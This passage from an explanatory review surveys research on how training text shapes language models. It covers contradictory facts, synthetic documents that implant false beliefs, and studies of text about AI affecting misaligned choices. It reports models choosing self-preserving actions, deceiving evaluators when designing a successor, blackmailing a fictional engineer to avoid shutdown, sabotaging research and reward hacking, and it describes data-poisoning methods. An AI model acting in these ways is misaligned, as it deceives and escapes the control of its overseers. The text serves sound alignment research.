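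When a prompt stopped just before the disputed name, the models on average gave the two answers nearly equal probability, such as 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL and 0.37 each in Qwen3 4B. These averages fit frequency matching, but a model could also produce them by firmly favoring one answer for some people and the other answer for the rest. However, when Pham and colleagues worded the prompt in five ways, each answer came first at least once for 49% of the people in GPT-2 XL and for 65% to 69% in the other models, so in many cases there was no firm choice. If framings behave similarly, rewording the prompt may change the measured default when the training documents are evenly split.

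Pham and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activity at each layer into a prediction of the next word, to locate the conflict. They compared each model with a version trained on only one biography per person. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both versions' predictions became steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, predictions became even more certain in the version trained without contradictions, but less certain in the other. The other models also showed the conflict only in their last few layers.

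Pham and colleagues then tried to change the answer by copying activity from the conflict-free version into the conflicted one. Replacing the activity of the most influential attention layer, which carries information from earlier words, switched the answer in 21% of cases in GPT-2 XL and in 59% to 67% in the other models. A more targeted method, which amplified the 30 attention heads (components of such layers) that most supported the other answer, succeeded in 84% to 99% of cases. The models had therefore kept the losing claim and could still produce it.

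Contradictions about real people and events were harder to reverse, and the targeted method succeeded in 48% to 78% of cases. Pham and colleagues attribute the difference to uncontrolled mentions of real names in the original training data. They also found little sign of a general mechanism for settling conflicts. Their results suggest that different parts of the network retrieve the two claims, and that the answer depends on which parts the prompt activates more strongly.

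### Contradicting what a model already knows

Invented people don't appear in a model's earlier training data, but the subjects of most real contradictions do. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible falsehood, such as Marseille being the capital of France. They wrote both versions in many styles, from forum posts to academic prose, and continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models on the mixture.

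When 10% of the new text contained the false versions, 5% to 9% of the models' answers were false. At 50%, between 27% and 33% were false, and at 90% or more, over 55% were, with a maximum of about 64%. Roughly 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version at every level, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones.

False answers therefore became more common as false text did, but when the text was evenly split between true and false, they still seem to have been somewhat less common than true answers. The original pretraining presumably still had some effect, though a small one considering how often a web corpus names Paris as the capital of France. When all the new text was false, preferences began to change after only about 100,000 tokens. This fits the Hubble finding that late text has a larger effect, although Churina and colleagues tested an extreme case, with no ordinary text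 in the mixture.

Concrete, common facts changed more than specialised ones. This is surprising if repetition in the original corpus protects a fact, as it seemed to when Yu, Merullo and Pavlick put false capitals in a prompt. But repetition may protect a fact against a false statement in a prompt without protecting it against further training on that statement.

### Which sources a model follows

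A document's style, as well as how often its claim appears, can affect which of two conflicting claims a model learns. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that when facts conflicted, models learned more readily from formal text with few spelling mistakes, and that this preference was stronger in larger models. The preference seems to depend on how often such text agrees with other documents. By changing how often text with a certain feature agreed with the majority, the researchers could create new preferences and remove old ones.

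Two older experiments tested whether models learn which sources are reliable. In *Taken out of context* (2023), two fictitious outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described the same chatbots differently, and further descriptions without a source agreed with one outlet more often than with the other. After fine-tuning on these descriptions, the models gave the answers of the outlet with more agreement. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) found a similar effect for new statements, using random strings as labels for a reliable and an unreliable source. A claim's influence can therefore depend on how often its source agrees with other text, as well as on how often the claim itself appears.

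A prestigious name may add little without such a record. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on documents that supported false claims, and varied the people and institutions the documents cited. The documents worked equally well whether they cited well-known names, invented names or none. But all the new documents agreed, so the study did not test what happens when a famous source contradicts an obscure one.

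### Claims labelled as false

Much of the text that repeats a false claim was written to warn readers about it, and a search for the claim also counts those warnings. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a warning stops a model from adopting the claim. In their standard method, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model, on 40,000 AI-written documents that treated one false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One such claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). The claims ranged from plausible accounts of recent events to blatant errors, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

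Without warnings, the models usually adopted all but the most blatantly false claims, and used them in related tasks such as writing software for an oven. This typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. Paraphrases of a single text were enough to change the models' answers to direct questions, but a wide range of documents made them much more likely to apply the claim in related reasoning.

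Repetition also made the models raise the subject unprompted. After training on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model might mention the drug when asked a general question about how American regulators assess treatments for rare diseases. This happened most when the training data had no ordinary web pages, and the standard method reduced it but did not eliminate it. This is unusually direct evidence that repeated text can affect answers to questions that do not ask about its subject.

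Slocum and colleagues then put a warning at the top of every document, saying the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were false. Both warnings made the models less likely to accept blatant errors but had little or no effect on the more plausible claims. When asked directly whether such a document was trustworthy, the models easily recognised that it was false.

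An instruction to pretend worked better. In this version, each training example was a conversation that began by telling the assistant that the facts were false but that it must act as if they were true. Without the instruction, the trained model no longer asserted the claims. The table compares the two kinds of label in documents and in conversations.

| Label | In documents | In conversations |
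|---|---|---|
| Warning that the content is false | Weakened blatant claims only | Weakened blatant claims only |
| Instruction to pretend it is true | Prevented blatant claims, partly weakened others | Prevented all the claims tested |

Neither the conversation format nor the instruction was enough alone. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the combination led the model to learn the claims as part of a role, separate from what it says in its normal character, but they did not test this directly.

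Conditional frequency does not easily explain why the warnings failed. In the new data, the claims always followed a warning, so a model that perfectly matched those frequencies would assert them after a warning and otherwise answer as before. Instead, the models asserted the claims even when a question came with no warning. This resembles the Copperton experiment, in which models trained on direct statements barely distinguished "is" from "is not".

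After the warning, however, these documents contained long passages supporting the false claim, whereas an ordinary fact-check usually states the claim briefly, explains why it is wrong and gives the correct information. The experiment shows that a label may not cancel the supporting detail in thousands of documents. It leaves open how a model would respond to thousands of articles that repeat a claim and explain why it is wrong.

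## What training text says about AI systems

Developers usually tell an assistant model that it is an AI. If the model then has to predict what an AI would do, the relevant training text is what people have written about AI systems. That includes decades of fiction about murderous robots and a growing research literature on how AI systems might deceive their developers. Some researchers worry that such text makes models more likely to behave in ways that conflict with their developers' intentions, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

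In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. The experiment with scripted Chinese news started from an existing model instead.

### Four versions of the training text

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more in midtraining. The midtraining text included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to prepare the models for the format of the later test.

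The first model trained on unfiltered text. For the second, Tice and colleagues used a list of keywords to flag documents about AI, which made up 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. They replaced the flagged documents with random draws from the rest, so the filtered model saw some of the remaining documents more than once. The third and fourth models trained on the unfiltered text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. In the third model's documents an AI misbehaves, and in the fourth's it behaves well.

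Other language models wrote these documents to match test questions, producing about 2,800 of each kind per question in forms such as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. In each document, an AI faces a situation like the one in the question and takes one of the two possible actions, and the text explains why the AI rejected the other.

### Choosing between two actions

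Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions from essays, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. The misaligned action always gives the AI something useful for many different goals, such as more resources or protection from being shut down.

In one question, the model has to design its successor. It can give the successor the goals in its developers' official specification, even though the model's own preferences may then disappear. Or it can make the successor loyal to the model's values while making it seem to evaluators to follow the specification.

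The artificial documents matched 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions, based on the textbook, had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends beyond the situations in the documents. Tice and colleagues asked every question in four wordings and with the options in both orders. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
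|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that guesses will choose the misaligned action half the time, and so will one that always picks the first option, since each question appears in both orders. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, which is close to chance, and its answers depended more on the order of the options than the other models' answers did. It may therefore have learned little about what an AI would do, rather than learned a tendency to misbehave. The documents about misbehaving AI raised its rate from just below chance to about chance, and had no effect on the held-out questions.

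Other versions give better evidence that such text can make a model prefer the misaligned action. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only during midtraining, the base model chose that action on 67% of the questions with matching documents and 60% of the held-out ones.

### Why adding text did more than removing it

Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the misaligned share by 36 percentage points, while removing most text about AI lowered it by 14. Doing both lowered it to 4%, only slightly better than adding the documents alone.

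Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had almost no examples of an AI behaving well or badly in a high-stakes situation. It would then have to base its answers on related subjects, such as how people behave at work, as the scarcity explanation predicts for a topic with little coverage. The added documents supplied the missing examples. Many also describe the AI considering the harmful action before rejecting it, so the model could learn which considerations matter as well as which action to choose.

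A simple frequency account can also produce a lopsided result, so this is weaker evidence for scarcity over repetition than it looks. Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus describe an AI facing such a choice, and the AI misbehaves in 900 of them. Adding 1,000 documents about misbehaviour raises the share that show misbehaviour from 90% to 95%, while adding 1,000 about good behaviour instead lowers it to 45%. A model that only matched frequencies would therefore change far more in the second case, even if scarcity had no special role.

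This account doesn't explain the starting point. A model that had learned a 90% share would choose the misaligned action about 90% of the time, but the unfiltered model did so 45% of the time. If the relevant text had instead been split about evenly, adding equal amounts to either side should have had roughly equal and opposite effects. But documents about good behaviour divided the odds of a misaligned choice by about 8, while documents about misbehaviour multiplied them by only 1.3.

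Something other than the balance of AI stories must have favoured the aligned answers. Ordinary text about people generally treats honesty as better than deception, and the options often make clear which action is respectable. Documents about well-behaved AI would then connect "AI" to a pattern the model had already learned from millions of documents about people.

Jose and Stastny (2026) offer some support for this idea in *Shallow Beliefs*. They added training documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but still became broadly misaligned when further training taught them to do it. Jose and Stastny conclude that artificial documents predictably steer later behaviour when they add a new association, but not when they have to override an existing one. If this applies to the 6.9-billion-parameter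 models, the large effect of good examples suggests that they added a new association, and that the models had not already firmly learned from web text that AI systems misbehave.

The scarcity explanation needs some care because, although well-behaved AI may have been rare in the original corpus, 2,800 documents per question is a lot of repetition. Tice and colleagues did not vary the amount systematically, but their checkpoints show that the base models reached roughly their final scores early in midtraining, so fewer documents might have been enough. Training models with 10, 100 and 1,000 documents per question would show whether the first few matter most, as the scarcity explanation predicts.

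### What survived post-training

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, mostly on Ai2's data for OLMo 3. Tice and colleagues repeated the test with a system prompt that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The table also includes versions that received the artificial documents only late in training. In the "final stage" versions, the documents made up half of an extra billion training tokens after midtraining. All figures cover the questions that had matching documents.

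| Artificial documents | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered | 45% | 34% |
| None, filtered | 31% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AI, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misbehaving AI, midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Misbehaving AI, final stage only | 74% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Well-behaved AI, final stage only | 1% | 9% |

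The difference in pretraining still had an effect after identical post-training. The model that had read about well-behaved AI throughout training chose the misaligned action on 9% of questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. On the held-out questions, the figures were 7% and 31%.

Part of the reason may be that the post-training data contained little about these situations. Its safety examples mostly teach a model to refuse dangerous or abusive requests, not to accept being shut down. More relevant examples might have narrowed the gap. Ai2's own OLMo 2 7B, which had no such documents added to its pretraining, scored 8% under the same system prompt, and OLMo 3 7B scored 13%. Both are more capable than the models in the experiment, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a model can reach a low score without such documents.

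The third row fits the hypothesis poorly. The model trained on the most text about misbehaving AI chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model, at 21% against 34%. The order was the same without a system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may help a model represent it clearly, making it easier to suppress in post-training. That can't be true of exposure in general, because the models that received the same kind of documents late in training chose the misaligned action more often than the unfiltered model, at 42% and 43%.

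The misaligned share of this model's answers had already fallen substantially before post-training, within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of documents about misbehaving AI had not changed. The researchers found no error in their set-up that would explain the drop.

Chance could also explain the 13-point gap. Each full training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, and Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so their error bars cover differences between prompts but not between training runs. If chance can produce a gap that large, the 6-point advantage that the filtered model kept after post-training is very weak evidence that filtering has a lasting effect. The 25-point effect of the documents about well-behaved AI is harder to attribute to chance, particularly because it recurred with filtered text and when the documents were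 added at different times.

The result counts against the simple view that more repetition has a stronger effect. Of the three versions with misbehaving AI, the one with about ten times as many of the documents as the others had the lowest misaligned share, both before and after post-training.

### Early or late?

The late additions matter because developers can apply them to a model they have already trained. Adding documents about well-behaved AI only during midtraining, roughly the last 9% of base training, produced 20 of the 24 points of improvement that remained after post-training. Adding them in the final stage produced all 24 with a tenth of the artificial text, or about 250 documents per question if spread evenly. This fits the Hubble experiments, in which late text left a stronger trace.

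The benefit of waiting depends on the prompt, though. Without a system prompt, the unfiltered model's misaligned share was 35%. Adding documents throughout training lowered it to 13%, and adding them in the final stage lowered it to 15%. Adding them in midtraining lowered it to 24%, about half the reduction from adding them throughout.

A different experiment favours starting early in pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. In about 10% of the documents, they inserted short first-person reflections in which an assistant comments on the preceding text in light of a written set of values. They gave one model the reflections throughout pretraining and another the same reflections only at the end.

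The early version followed the written values more closely than the late version. It also made better choices in moral dilemmas that the reflections had not targeted, where the late version did no better than a model trained without reflections. The early version's lead on risky choices was about 4 points in a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, and about 19 points in the larger one. Late reflections were still enough to make a model resist prompts designed to get around its safety training.

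The results may disagree because the models had to learn different things. Tice and colleagues supplied accounts of the situations in the test, and recent examples may be enough to answer questions about those. Minder and colleagues tested whether a model would apply general values to new situations, which may depend on seeing those values in many contexts. Their gains also shrank when the post-training conversations did not match the character in the reflections. Neither team tried the other's documents, so this explanation is a guess.

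### Does a model spring back?

If pretraining leaves lasting tendencies, further training might bring them back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. They treat a model as a compressor of all the data it has trained on, and derive how its fit to each dataset changes when it receives a little more training on something else. Under their assumptions, the change is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset:

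change in fit to dataset i ∝ 1 / size of dataset i

If the pretraining corpus is a thousand times as large as the alignment data, a small disturbance should damage the model's fit to the alignment data about a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining corpus. The model would then drift back towards its behaviour before alignment. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further under the same force.

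The main experiment fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline was rapid at first, then slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

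It's hard to tell from this experiment whether the models were reverting to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, because training on unsafe answers would make a model less safe even if it had no tendency to revert. Further training unrelated to safety is a cleaner test. Tice and colleagues gave their post-trained models another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The misaligned shares stayed at about their post-training levels, regardless of what was in the models' pretraining data, so there was no sign of elasticity.

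Pretraining on good examples did not protect the models against harmful fine-tuning, though. When the researchers fine-tuned all four on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, every model began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. None was consistently more resistant than the others.

A much smaller amount of training data can also reverse what a model learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later pointed to different crews, the model followed the charter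 90% of the time.

This figure fell to 13% when 164 of the examples, or 2%, were replaced with ones in which the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing the cheaper crew. In conversation, the model still showed knowledge of the charter and expressed support for it about as often as before.

This looks like the opposite of elasticity, since a tiny amount of late text outweighed much more earlier text. Conditional frequency offers a simple explanation. Only 2% of the fine-tuning examples distinguished the two motives, and all of them favoured the lower price. A developer who looked only at the overall percentage would miss this.

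### From test questions to behaviour

An assistant could pick the honest option in a two-line multiple-choice scenario and still hide a mistake while working on a real task. Tice and colleagues accept that their questions are simplistic, and explain that models of this size can't handle long tasks with tools. They used their computing budget on many small models to compare more kinds of training text.

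They also checked that the questions measure what they are meant to. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. The models they had fine-tuned on harmful advice also scored worse. These checks show that the answers are labelled correctly, but they don't show that a model with a low score will behave well.

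In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this with the same artificial documents and a much more capable model, similar in size to its o4-mini. One version trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training on mathematics and programming tasks, but no safety training.

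On the original two-option questions, the three versions scored in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and all three chose the aligned action more often. That order did not hold on more realistic tests. In five of seven conversational tests, including one based on real ChatGPT conversations that tended to produce deception, the versions with good and bad examples scored about the same. The version with good examples did better than the one with bad examples on a blackmail scenario but worse on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. In tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

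In every conversational test, the model behaved at least as well after training on either kind of document as it did without them. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment makes the subject more prominent to the model, however the stories end. This effect might also explain why the smaller model trained on text about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining ended up better than the unfiltered one.

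OpenAI added only a small amount of data, and only after pretraining, so larger or earlier additions might still have a lasting effect. But the experiment shows that a difference on the two-option test need not carry over to other settings. Reinforcement learning may be part of the reason, since Tice and colleagues did not use it. In a version of the trading experiment with a smaller model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

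### Documents that resemble the test

The questions with matching documents are an easy test, because the model was trained on thousands of accounts of an AI in the same situation. But the effect was just as large on the held-out questions, where the share of misaligned answers fell from 40% to 6%. This rules out simple recall of particular scenarios. The two sets of questions are still similar, because a single model wrote both in the same format and both cover subjects such as deception and the pursuit of power.

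Tice and colleagues also tried adding classic novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, and a collection of stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both did far worse than the documents based on test questions. The researchers acknowledge that those documents may have done better mainly because they resembled the test. Stories also contain a lot of scenery and plot, and a small model may be unable to apply a lesson from an everyday adventure to a question about sabotage.

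The effect also appears fairly narrow on personality tests. Training on documents about well-behaved AI lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but barely changed broader traits such as extraversion. Post-training removed most of the differences.

Anthropic has had more success with fiction. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from a test in which earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained a base model on stories about AI systems that behave admirably and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The stories did not concern blackmail or similar dilemmas. Training on a large set of both kinds of text lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in their experiments such improvements lasted through reinforcement learning.

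Kutasov and colleagues attribute this behaviour to a scarcity of relevant examples in post-training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations that included no examples of the model using tools to act on its own. They think that when the model had to act this way, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently taught the model to associate good behaviour with the Claude character more than with AI systems in general.

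Conversations, like documents, could fill the gap. Training on three million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour on three such tests from 22% to 3% or less. Rewriting the answers to fit Anthropic's principles more closely was the decisive step in preparing these conversations.

Examples still seem to matter more than descriptions. The charter in the trading world had two rules that never affected the fine-tuning examples. Midtraining on the charter raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed these rules from 19% to 53%. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues swapped the documents that showed dispatchers applying the two rules for the same amount of text describing dispatchers who follow them.

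### What the filter removed

The keyword filter removed much more than stories about dangerous machines. It deleted any document that contained a term such as "transformer" or the name of an AI company, and any document that combined a word like "robot" with one from several lists of suspicious words. One of those lists included "goals", so the filter could have deleted a report on a robot football match. It did delete a news article about a public meeting on military ethics and a podcast transcript, much of which advertised a networking course.

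Tice and colleagues chose this approach to catch every one of 230 sample documents that portrayed AI or other intelligent beings in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the corpus. They accepted many false alarms to do so. They don't recommend the filter for commercial models. They also report that the filtered model scored almost the same as the unfiltered one on general ability, averaging 48% compared with 49% over seven tests.

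The drop from 45% to 31% can't be attributed to removing negative portrayals alone, because the filter also removed neutral and favourable text about AI and a good deal of writing about software, biology and the military. These extra deletions may have affected the answers about AI even though the models were equally able. Removing a random 9% of documents from one corpus, and only the unfavourable portrayals of AI from another, would separate these possibilities.
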